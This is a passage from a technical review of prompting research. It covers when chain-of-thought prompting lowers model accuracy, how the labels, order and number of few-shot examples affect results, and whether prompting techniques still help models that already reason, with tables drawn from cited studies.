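The table gives results for the three models evaluated on all six tests, with the direct prompt before the arrow and CoT after it. The figures are accuracies in percent, except in the vehicles test, where they are the average number of passes through the list the model needed, so lower is better.

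| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammars | 87.5 → 64.4 | 65.9 → 67.7 | 70.7 → 62.7 |
| Faces | 64.0 → 51.2 | 97.8 → 94.8 | 44.0 → 29.6 |
| Vehicles (passes) | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| Contradictions (largest set) | 53.2 → 93.9 | 65.2 → 67.5 | 62.7 → 58.8 |
| Tilting cups | 38 → 40 | 42 → 38 | 42 → 38 |
| Apartments (closest choices) | 47 → 45 | 50 → 62 | 35 → 50 |

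CoT lowered accuracy on the grammars for seven of eight models and on the faces for all six models, though one of the six losses could be due to chance. (CoT also lowered accuracy for every model tested on FewMMBench, another benchmark that includes images.) On the vehicles, GPT-4o with CoT got stuck at about eight correct labels out of ten, which is what the 80% rule gives by itself, even though its prompt contained all the right answers.

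The paper's best-known figure, a loss of 36.3 points on the grammars, compares two different models. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before it replies, scored 57.7% on 440 of the problems, and GPT-4o scored 94.0% on them with a direct prompt. GPT-4o's own accuracy fell almost as much with CoT, to 62.5%. Tree-of-thought, a method in which the model explores several lines of reasoning, raised that only to 64.6%.

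### How well does the human analogy hold?

For the three tasks that met both conditions, the analogy predicted the direction of the change in 16 of 17 combinations of model and task, but not its size. On the grammars, the effect ranged from a loss of 23.1 points for GPT-4o to a gain of 1.8 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though that gain could be due to chance.

The other three tasks are a weaker test of the analogy because Liu and colleagues predicted only that performance would not necessarily fall, and almost any result fits that prediction. Their 2024 version reported no harm from CoT on these tasks, but Claude 3 Opus did worse with CoT on all three sets of contradictions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model without CoT, fell from 73.2% to 68.2% on the largest set. In the version published in 2025, Liu and colleagues call the effects on these tasks mixed. Llama 3.1 70B dropped from 42% to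 6% on the closest apartment choices because it often failed to return an answer after deliberating.

The second condition also depends on the researcher's judgement, and it covers very different situations. Models differ from people in memory on the apartment task, but for the contradiction task the argument is only that the models were already bad at it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had to change the tasks to run them on models, and that chain-of-thought might have hurt performance on other versions.

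The analogy is a better way to find failures than ordinary benchmarks. On their conference poster, Liu and colleagues compare their 50 results with 378 comparisons from Sprague and colleagues, and find that their own results include significantly more losses and larger ones. The 50 results come from only six tasks, though, so they aren't independent attempts to find a loss. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the account to tests of implicit social bias, which may also depend on picking up statistical patterns, and reports important limits to the account there.

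### Working out a rule from examples

In some tasks, such as learning a grammar from 15 words, the model has to infer a hidden rule from examples and apply it to something new. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, tested 16 models on nine datasets of this kind, including puzzles that involve turning one grid of symbols into another, translations into invented languages, and functions on lists of numbers. The direct and CoT prompts contained the same examples, none of which showed any reasoning.

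Direct answers were 5.1 points more accurate on average than chain-of-thought (CoT) answers. On the two datasets that allowed it, the gap grew as the researchers increased the number of examples from 3 to 15. The gap was widest on the grid puzzles and similar symbolic tasks, where direct answers had a relative accuracy advantage of 42%, compared with 10% on the language tasks. Larger models such as GPT-4o sometimes did about as well with CoT as without it.

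This is compatible with the finding that CoT helps most with symbolic work, because CoT helps a model execute rules, and here the model has to find the rule first. Zheng and colleagues measured the two steps separately on two datasets with known rules, and the models were consistently worse at inferring a rule than at applying the correct one.

They also tested whether text between the examples and the answer lowers accuracy regardless of its content. The models wrote filler before answering, either Shakespeare sonnets or a countdown from a given number, and accuracy generally fell as the filler grew longer. In another experiment, the researchers moved a model's written reasoning to before the examples, so that nothing separated the examples from the answer. Accuracy rose substantially but stayed below that of a direct prompt. On two datasets, filler reduced accuracy less than real reasoning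 did, so the content of the reasoning must also contribute to the drop.

The models also often got the right answer after stating the wrong rule. On the MiniSCAN dataset, they inferred and applied the rule correctly in 5.3% of cases, yet their accuracy with CoT was 16.7%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a CoT answer draws on both the written reasoning and the unwritten pattern recognition behind a direct answer, and that a bad written rule interferes with the pattern recognition. This would explain the losses on artificial grammars without appealing to human psychology.

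### Losing track of the instructions

Many requests to a model constrain the form of the reply as well as its content. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, tested how CoT affects how well models follow such constraints, using two benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with one to three constraints that a program can check, such as "write at least 400 words". ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions whose constraints depend on one another, and a reply that breaks one constraint also fails every constraint that depends on it. The score is the share of constraints the reply satisfies.

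CoT lowered the scores of 13 of 14 models on IFEval and of every model on ComplexBench. On IFEval, Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%.

Li and colleagues read through the cases in which reasoning changed the result. Reasoning helped with formatting, such as producing valid JSON (a standard data format), and with exact wording, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model planned the content but neglected a simple requirement like a word limit, or added something helpful that broke a rule, such as an English explanation in a reply that had to be entirely in another language.

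To look for a mechanism, they measured attention. When a transformer produces a token, it gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much that token influences the result, and the weights add up to 1. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o identify the words in each prompt that state a constraint. If C is the set of those tokens and a(j) is the weight on token j, then

constraint attention = (1/|C|) × the sum of a(j) over all j in C

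They averaged the model's attention to the constraints over the tokens of the final answer, with and without CoT, and took the difference. Attention was usually lower with CoT. In tests with a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, it fell further on average when CoT made the reply worse.

This measure of attention would probably fall even if reasoning did no harm. A model that spread its attention evenly over 200 earlier tokens would give each one 0.5%, and after 300 more tokens of reasoning it would give each one 0.2%. Li and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between the length of the reasoning and how well the model followed instructions, so this dilution is unlikely to fully explain the errors. But they did not test whether restoring the attention removed the errors, so the link between attention and failure is only a correlation.

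They then tried four remedies: putting corrected examples of typical failures in the prompt, having the model check and revise its reply, letting the model decide whether to reason, and training a separate classifier to make that decision for each instruction. The table gives some IFEval scores, in percent, for two of the remedies.

| Model | No reasoning | CoT | CoT, then self-check | Classifier decides |
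|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 90.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.9 | 79.5 | 81.7 | 85.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 74.3 | 68.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 55.6 | 55.1 |

Li and colleagues recommend the classifier as the most consistent remedy, but they compare each remedy with CoT. Compared with using no reasoning, the classifier made most models slightly worse on IFEval and left them about level on ComplexBench. For those models, the simplest remedy is not to ask for reasoning.

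Self-checking, which requires a second pass, raised several models above their no-reasoning scores on IFEval but made 10 of 14 models worse than CoT alone on ComplexBench. Letting the model decide whether to reason improved on CoT for every model on ComplexBench, although models reasoned more often than was useful. The corrected examples were the least reliable remedy, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 79.5% to 87.4% on IFEval but cutting Llama 3.1 70B from 77.3% to 44.5%.

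### Reasoning modes on social and character-level tasks

Some of the more recent reports of losses come from switching a reasoning mode on and off, or from comparing a reasoning model with a different model. They are only indirect evidence about prompting, because a model in a reasoning mode writes far more than one given a chain-of-thought prompt.

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested nine models on three benchmarks of it. HiToM asks about beliefs nested up to four levels deep, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks an object is. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a broad range of mental states. The cleanest comparisons are within the Qwen3 models, which can run in either mode:

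| Accuracy (%), reasoning off → on | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

Errors on HiToM clustered in the longest replies, and Gong and colleagues infer that prolonged reasoning collapses on difficult social questions. But some of these replies may simply have been cut off before reaching an answer. The researchers capped replies at 2,048 tokens wherever the model allowed it, and wrong replies from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, were most common at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly where such a cap would fall. Either explanation could account for what happened when they stopped Qwen3 8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer. Its accuracy on HiToM rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, well above its score without reasoning.

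On the same benchmark, an ordinary CoT prompt helped models that were not in a reasoning mode, raising DeepSeek-V3 from 66.5% to 72.3% and Qwen3 32B from 52.5% to 64.7%. The study's main results give higher baselines of 69.4% and 58.6%, which halve the gains. Even so, a loss from a reasoning mode doesn't imply a loss from a CoT prompt.

*PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian et al., 2026) tested models on 200 discussions from a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. Given the opening post and one reply, a model had to predict the poster's next belief, emotion and intention, with 400 multiple-choice questions for each. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3.5 models of three sizes lowered accuracy on beliefs by 1.5 to 2.5 points. On emotions, it raised the accuracy of the two larger models by 5.5 and 7.75 points and left the smallest at chance. The losses on beliefs are six to ten questions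 each, so they are notable only because they appear at all three sizes.

Reasoning lets a model check the letters in a word step by step, but this is difficult because one token often contains several letters. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked models whether 800 strings were palindromes, meaning that they read the same in both directions. The effect of reasoning on Qwen3.6 27B depended on the number of examples in the prompt. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5% with no examples, but lowered it from 89.9% to 81.9% with one example and from 95.2% to 88.6% with four. With four examples and reasoning, the model almost never accepted a false palindrome but missed 23% of the real ones, compared with 9% without reasoning. Gemma 4 31B did about equally well with and without reasoning. Larni and colleagues point out that turning reasoning on or off also changes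 the conversation format and the permitted length of the reply, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

### Does too much reasoning spoil easy questions?

A common explanation for such losses is "overthinking", in which a model finds the right answer, then keeps reasoning and switches to a wrong one. If this happened often, it should show up on easy questions. In *OptimalThinkingBench*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 33 models on 1,327 simple questions from 72 fields and 133 of the easiest MATH problems. They found individual cases of overthinking but little sign that it lowers accuracy overall. Averaged over the Qwen3 models, accuracy was 97.0% with the reasoning mode and 94.5% without it. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 99.3% with reasoning and 97.4% without. The clear drawback was length, as the Qwen3 models used about 1,500 tokens to reason about questions such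 as how many centimetres are in a metre.

When Qwen3 models were already reasoning, adding "Let's think step by step" to their prompts lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points but made the reasoning 10% longer.

The benchmark by Aggarwal and colleagues couldn't have detected some kinds of accuracy loss. They kept a general question only if Llama 4 Maverick, a model without a reasoning mode, answered it correctly eight times out of eight. This removed ambiguous questions and left mostly plain facts and simple sums, with no questions that resemble inferring a grammar or recognising a face.

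Results on trick questions are more mixed. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tests models on 100 brainteasers that people find trivial, such as whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car across the street. Reasoning modes raised overall scores by 3.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 points for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on questions about everyday physics, but each category has only five questions, and the loss amounts to four replies out of 15.

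### Could anyone have predicted the losses?

In most cases where CoT prompts made answers worse, the prompt already contained what a direct answer needed, such as the grammar words, the photographs, the earlier feedback or the list of constraints. The reasoning then placed a poorer version of that information next to the answer, such as a rule that fits eight vehicles out of ten, or a content plan that leaves out the ban on commas. Zheng and colleagues' experiments with filler and relocated reasoning come closest to testing this idea, and they support it only for tasks that involve inferring a rule.

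A researcher could use this to identify tasks where CoT might hurt, as Liu and colleagues did with the psychological literature. Predicting a loss for a particular model is harder, because the model must first do reasonably well without reasoning, and the only way to find that out is to run the direct prompt. Li and colleagues' classifier predicted whether CoT would improve the reply to a given instruction, with a validation accuracy of 75% to 92%. But they had to train a new classifier for each model, on instructions that the model had already answered with and without CoT.

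## When do few-shot examples help, and how many are enough?

Most few-shot prompts pair each question with only an answer, so they can't help by getting the model to write out its steps. Suppose the task is to sort news articles into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology, and the prompt contains one example, a report of a football match labeled "Sports". From this the model can learn what kind of text to expect, one of the possible labels, and that the answer is a single label written after the article. It also gets a little evidence about which articles get which labels.

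If the gain comes mainly from the format and the labels, one or two examples should be enough, and a clear instruction might work as well. If the model learns the rule from the examples, more of them should keep helping, and mistakes in them should hurt performance.

### Do the labels in the examples have to be correct?

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this by putting wrong answers in the examples. They used 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, with 16 examples per prompt, and six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. They ran each model in two ways and counted the results as 12 models. The direct method chooses the permitted label to which the model gives the highest probability after the input. The channel method chooses the permitted label that makes the input most probable. Both methods always choose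 a permitted label, so every prediction can be scored.

Correct examples usually beat no examples by a wide margin. When Min and colleagues replaced every label with a random permitted one, scores fell by only 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. With two possible labels, a random one is right half the time, so they also tried examples whose labels were all wrong. In three of four combinations of model and task type, these examples kept 92% to 100% of the gain over no examples. In the fourth, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on classification, the score fell by nearly 10 points but stayed above the score without examples.

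They then changed the other parts of the examples:

| Change to the examples | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Random permitted labels instead of correct ones | 0 to 5 points lower |
| Random sentences from unrelated text instead of real inputs | 3 to 16 points lower in three of four set-ups |
| Random English words instead of the permitted labels | 5 to 16 points lower with the direct method, 0 to 2 with the channel method |
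| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | Close to the score without examples, or worse |

Min and colleagues conclude that examples mostly help a model use an association it already has, such as the one between a favourable review and the word "positive". They warn that examples may not help at all with a task whose rule the model did not learn in training.

There are some large exceptions to these averages. On a set of sentences from financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. Min and colleagues also cite a later experiment by Kim and colleagues (2022), in which reversing the labels substantially lowered classification scores. Model size seems to matter too. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 finding that large models can set aside what they learned in training and follow examples with contradictory labels,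 while small models can't. Wrong labels may therefore have done little harm partly because of the models in use in 2022, and it would be risky to assume the same of a larger model.

Later work kept the main finding but distinguished two ways a model can use examples. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) calls them task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model identifies a task it saw in training from the inputs and labels alone, as with film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative", so it doesn't matter which label goes with which review. In task learning, the model works out a new rule from the pairs, so the pairing is essential. *When Context Sticks* (April 2026) still describes the loss from random labels as often modest, and says that examples may help by showing the labels and the format.

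### Why the order of the examples matters

The examples can also push a model towards a particular answer. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters four labelled film reviews and asked it to label more. Reordering the same four reviews could move its accuracy from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%. They traced the instability to three biases:

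- Majority-label bias: the model favours the label that is most frequent in the prompt. With a single example, it often just repeats that example's label. On a dataset with 14 topics, adding one example lowered average accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%.
- Recency bias: the model favours labels near the end of the prompt. With three positive reviews followed by one negative, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.
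- Common-token bias: the model favours words that are frequent in its training text. On the 14 topics, which were equally common, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Zhao and colleagues corrected for all three with a method they call contextual calibration. They kept the examples but replaced the new input with a placeholder such as "N/A", which should get 50% for each of two labels. Any other result is bias, and dividing by it removes the bias:

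adjusted score of a label = its probability for the real input / its probability for "N/A"

With one prompt, the model gave the input "N/A" a score of 61.8% positive and 38.2% negative. If a real review then gets 60% positive and 40% negative, dividing by the "N/A" scores gives 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the prediction changes to negative. This correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points and made accuracy vary less between prompts.

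Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested models on all 24 orders of four examples. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy on film reviews and others about 50%. Calibration raised accuracy, but the differences between orders stayed large, and adding more examples didn't reliably reduce them.

An order of examples that worked well for one model often worked badly for another. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. The correlation between the orders' scores on the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 was only 0.05. On film reviews, scores varied much less across orders with the larger GPT-3 than with the smaller one, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 10.7 points. But the larger model's standard deviation was still 7.3 points when classifying sentences as subjective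 or objective.

Lu and colleagues noticed that bad orders usually made the model give nearly every input the same label, and they used this to pick an order without any extra labelled data. The model first generates some new inputs from each of the candidate prompts. It then labels all of these under every order, and the researchers choose the order with the highest entropy,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

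where p(v) is the share of inputs that received label v. H is largest when the labels are evenly spread. For the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, this raised accuracy on film reviews from an average of 66.8% to 81.8%, while the best order for each set of examples averaged 86.1%. The method has an obvious weakness on tasks where one label really is much more common than the others, because there an even spread is the wrong target.

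Later research has mostly confirmed the problem. *Order Matters* (2025) cites several studies in which order made about as much difference as the choice of examples. *OptiSeq* (2025) found that the best order depends on both the examples and the model, so it is hard to predict from the prompt. Recency bias also appears in newer models that take images. *SMMILE* (2025), a benchmark of medical questions with images, tested 69 questions where at least one example had the same answer as the question. Moving that example to the end of the list affected the models' predictions.

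A few-shot score therefore depends on which examples are in the prompt and what order they appear in. A study that reports only one set for each number of examples can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the examples chosen.

### How many examples: 0 to 8 on news articles

That problem affects one of the most detailed recent studies of the number of examples. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, July 2026) tested five models on 200 articles from AG News, a dataset with the four news categories described above. The prompt listed the categories and asked for only the category name. The table gives macro-F1 (out of 1) for each number of examples.

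| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

One example brought Llama 3.1 8B up from a poor zero-shot score, while two examples took Llama 3.3 70B from the best zero-shot score of the five models to 0.635. The choice of articles is unlikely to explain either change, but it could explain the gains for Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini. Dwivedi and Soni estimate that confirming gains of that size would take at least 700 articles.

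They sort the five models into four types: those that barely need examples, those that need one to get the format right, those that do best without any, and those that get worse and then partly recover. Four types is a lot to infer from five models on one dataset. They also tested only one fixed set of examples at each count, always grouped by category. A prompt with one, two, three or five examples can't represent four categories equally, and one with two examples shows at most half of the labels. The biases that Zhao and colleagues described could explain some of the rises and falls in scores, including Llama 3.3 70B's low point at two examples. They explain less well why its score with eight examples, two per category, was still 0.126 below its zero-shot score.

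Dwivedi and Soni suggest that a few examples lead the larger Llama model to reason through a question when it should answer directly, but they did not test this. They also suggest that Llama 3.1 8B's performance collapsed at eight examples because the prompt was too long for it to handle. That seems unlikely, because the model accepts up to 128,000 tokens and eight news articles use only a small fraction of that.

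### Up to 160 examples, and which ones

Tang and colleagues, who work at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, tested far more examples on a more specialised task. A software requirement is functional if it states what the program must do and non-functional if it concerns a quality such as security or speed. The researchers had seven models classify requirements from two datasets, PROMISE and PURE, with 0 to 160 examples. They chose the examples in three ways:

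- at random;
- by similarity of meaning, with a second model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists;
- by TF-IDF, a measure that gives a word more weight if it is frequent in a sentence and rare in the rest of the collection, so that two sentences count as similar when they share distinctive words.

TF-IDF, the simple word-matching method, worked best for six of the seven models. All three methods took examples from each class in turn so that common classes did not crowd out rare ones.

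On PURE, the larger dataset, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B peaked at roughly 5 to 20 examples and then slowly declined, which Tang and colleagues call over-prompting. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral 7B kept improving, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start. In a later test on PROMISE, Llama 3.2 3B correctly labelled 98% of the functional requirements but only 24% of the non-functional ones. Lu and colleagues saw similarly lopsided labelling when the examples were in a bad order.

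With 10 to 20 well-chosen examples, Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 score of 95% on PROMISE, one point above the best model other researchers had fine-tuned for the task. That is a good result for a small general-purpose model, but the lead is too small to mean much, especially because Tang and colleagues chose the number of examples using the same dataset.

They also tried a harder version of the task with 12 classes. The two Llama models and Gemma 3 4B declined steeply as the number of examples grew, whereas DeepSeek-V3 was still improving between 120 and 160. GPT-4o's F1 score was surprisingly low, at 76%. Tang and colleagues suspected that the dataset's labels, which follow an old version of an international standard for software quality, conflicted with the newer version in the model's training text. When they relabelled the data to match the current standard, GPT-4o's score rose to 90.5%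 and all the models needed fewer examples to reach their best scores. This fits the idea that a model needs more examples when the labels differ from what it learned in training, although relabelling also made the task easier by reducing the number of classes from 12 to 9.

Choosing similar examples doesn't always help. In *FEWMMBENCH*, Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (2026) tested 26 openly available models that accept images, with up to 9 billion parameters, on nine kinds of task such as counting objects and recognising actions. They compared zero, four and eight examples, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the question. Random and similar examples gave nearly identical results for almost all models and tasks, and eight examples were no better than four overall.

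The gains from examples depended mainly on the kind of model. Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, already did well without examples, and adding some changed their accuracy little or lowered it slightly. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, gained much more, in some cases over ten points. GPT-3, which made few-shot prompting famous, was a base model, so the large gains in the early papers are weak evidence of how much examples help the instruction-tuned models most people use now.

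*How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (November 2026) studied natural language inference, the text-only task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. Across three datasets, the best number of examples ranged from 2 to 10 for Mistral and from 1 to 15 for Llama 3.2, while Gemma 2 and Phi 4 generally did best with 10 or 15. No single number was best for all the models or all the datasets, though picking the best of many settings partly selects for noise.

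These studies agree more on a range than on an exact number of examples. Performance usually peaked at 20 examples or fewer, and Min and colleagues had already found little improvement beyond eight. Using more than 20 helped a few models, mainly on a task with many classes. Zero-shot prompting is also worth testing, since it worked best for two of the five models on AG News.

### Is the gain in the format or in the task?

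Examples can raise a score simply by making replies readable. If r is the share of replies from which the evaluator can read an answer, and a is the accuracy among those replies, then

accuracy = r × a

Suppose that without examples a model gives a readable answer 60% of the time and is right in 85% of those cases, for an accuracy of 51%. With one example, all its replies are readable and 86% are right. The gain is 35 points, but accuracy among readable replies rose by only one point, so almost all of the gain comes from the format. (This assumes that the questions with unreadable replies were no harder than the rest.)

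On AG News, the first example raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 0.340 and the second by 0.002. One article probably wouldn't be enough to teach a model what counts as business news, and Dwivedi and Soni conclude that the model already knew the categories but needed to see the answer format. This is indirect evidence, though, and a count of unreadable replies with and without the example would be better.

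Min and colleagues used a scoring method that always returned a permitted label, so the gains they found can't come from more readable replies. Their examples helped models recognise the task, which is different from learning a new rule.

In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (September 2026), Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour looked more closely at which parts of an example matter. They started with a prompt whose examples turn a request for a Python program into numbered constraints and a logical formula. For instance, a request for a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a new list becomes C1, C2, C3 and so on, joined by "and". They shortened the examples with delta debugging, a technique programmers use to find the smallest input that triggers a bug. The procedure deletes a chunk of text, runs the model again, and restores the chunk if the output no longer matches the output from the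 full prompt. It repeats this with smaller chunks until it can't remove any more.

Across six models, each at two randomness settings, it removed an average of 65.3% of the characters, ranging from 38.4% with Mistral Small 24B to 87.3% with Llama 3.3 70B. It cut 72.6% of the notes on how one request related to the previous one, but more often kept the constraints, the formulas and labels such as P1 and C1. Larger models generally needed less text, but Gemma 2 9B needed less than Mistral Small, which is more than twice its size.

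The shortest prompts were also the least portable. The version for Llama 3.3 70B had about 29 tokens, and with it other models reproduced about half the required constraints on average. Gemma 2's version had about 90 tokens and worked on all five other models, with an average of 96.7%.

Alfageeh and colleagues take this as support for the finding by Min and colleagues that the pattern of an example matters more than its content. On this task, however, the model mostly has to learn the pattern, since nobody could guess the notation without seeing it. The study also tested only one original prompt on two cases, and it used the same two cases to decide what to delete, so the shortened prompts may lack text that other requests would need.

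To show that examples improve problem-solving itself, a researcher needs a task that the model can't simply recognise and a baseline that already specifies the format. Some experiments on chain-of-thought meet the first condition. Liu and colleagues, for example, used artificial grammars that could not have been in any model's training data, yet GPT-4o with a direct prompt judged new words far better than chance.

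Fioravanti, Zavatteri and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning*, come closer to meeting both. They reversed a rule of arithmetic so that addition comes before multiplication, which makes 3 + 2 × 4 equal to 20 instead of 11. Every prompt, with or without examples, stated the reversed rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a separate instruction specified the answer format.

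The examples showed each step of the calculation. The researchers drew some sets at random from expressions like the test questions. For other sets, they had a model work through a list of practice expressions, and whenever it got one wrong, they added that expression and its correct solution to the prompt. The table shows results on the simplest expressions with no examples, ten random examples, and ten examples the model had gotten wrong, for the two models that had no built-in reasoning mode.

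| Accuracy (%) | Gemini 2.0 Flash: none | Random | Simple mistakes | DeepSeek chat: none | Random | Simple mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level of brackets | 63.5 | 90.5 | 96.7 | 70.5 | 77.0 | 84.5 |
| Two levels | 35.0 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 33.8 | 39.0 | 43.5 |
| Three levels | 14.5 | 13.7 | 14.6 | 17.5 | 21.3 | 21.4 |

With one level of brackets, Gemini 2.0 Flash gained up to 33 points, which is hard to attribute to the format alone. The prompt already stated the rule, so the examples must have helped the model apply it consistently despite its tendency to multiply first. Because the examples showed worked steps, the result supports few-shot chain-of-thought more directly than it supports examples with bare answers. Bare answers might even do harm on such a task by making the model less likely to reason.

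Simple examples generally worked better than examples as difficult as the test questions. Accuracy levelled off at about ten examples and usually fell beyond 50. On expressions with three levels of brackets, the best set of ten examples raised accuracy by 4.1 points for DeepSeek chat and by 0.1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

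## Do the gains survive in models that already reason?

Almost all the gains described so far come from models that wrote out their steps only when prompted to. Reasoning models do this by default, so if a CoT prompt helps mainly by getting a model to reason before it answers, it should add little for them. The effect of examples is harder to predict, because they can give a model information it lacks but can also make it depart from the approach it learned in training.

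### How training takes over the prompt's job

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes one way to train this habit into a model. The company started from a base model and gave it no worked solutions to copy. For each training question, the model wrote 16 replies. A program rewarded a reply for a correct final answer and for marking off its reasoning in the required format, but did not judge the reasoning itself. The training algorithm then scored each reply against its group:

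score = (the reply's reward − the average reward of the 16) / the standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training makes replies with a positive score more likely and replies with a negative score less likely. Suppose all 16 replies follow the format and four are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct reply scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. (The format reward is the same for every reply here, so it cancels out.)

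Over this training, accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The replies grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the model began to check its results and try other approaches. The training template told the model to reason before answering every question, so the training in effect included a CoT instruction. DeepSeek added further training stages to produce the released model, DeepSeek-R1, and distilled it by training existing smaller models on its output.

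### Eight prompting techniques, with and without reasoning

In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) tested whether prompting techniques still help models that already reason. They compared eight techniques, including the direct prompt, on ten multiple-choice datasets with a total of 4,348 questions on subjects such as medicine, physics, competition mathematics and industrial sensors. Every prompt asked for the answer in the same format, the same program extracted it, and each model gave one reply per question. They ran 480,927 evaluations across all models and settings.

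They ran all eight techniques on 12 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. Eight configurations, from the Llama, Mistral and Granite families, ran without reasoning. The other four, GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 8 and 30 billion, reason natively. The direct prompt asked only for the letter of the answer, and its accuracy averaged 48.27% in the configurations without reasoning and 70.84% in those with it. The table gives the gains over that prompt in percentage points.

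| Technique | What the prompt asks for | Eight configurations without reasoning | Four that reason natively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Analogical | Make up three similar problems, solve them, then answer | +4.69 | −0.37 |
| Plan-and-Solve | Gather information, make a plan, answer step by step | +4.61 | −0.51 |
| CoT | Think step by step | +4.41 | −0.14 |
| CoT-Expert | Think step by step as a reliability engineer | +4.25 | −0.50 |
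| CoT-Inductive | Reason inductively, step by step | +3.92 | −0.17 |
| Self-Generate | Write a background document, then answer from it | −1.09 | −2.95 |
| Prompt-Repeat | The direct prompt, several times over | −1.15 | −0.39 |

Without built-in reasoning, all five techniques that ask the model to reason helped, and the gains were far too consistent to be chance. The best and worst techniques were only 0.77 points apart, and no differences among the five were significant. A single sentence did about as well as a template that had the model invent and solve three extra problems. The gain of about four points is close to the 4.2 points that Sprague and colleagues found on knowledge benchmarks, which resemble many of these datasets.

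No technique improved on the direct prompt in the four configurations that reason natively. Six techniques stayed within 0.51 points of it, and chance could easily explain those differences. Plain CoT, for instance, beat the direct prompt in 21 of the 40 model-dataset pairings and lost in 16. Aggarwal and colleagues had found much the same when they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompts for Qwen3 models that were already reasoning.

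Preet and colleagues conclude that the five helpful techniques all work by moving the model from answering at once to working towards an answer, and that the details of the wording add little. A model that already works this way has nothing to gain from them. The loss from Self-Generate also makes sense, because the model answers from a text it wrote itself, which may be wrong. The study supports this explanation only indirectly, since it varied the prompts and didn't examine the reasoning.

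The contrast between the two groups could also arise simply because they consist of different models and the reasoning group started 22.6 points higher. Testing the same techniques on one model with its reasoning switched on and then off would separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between models.

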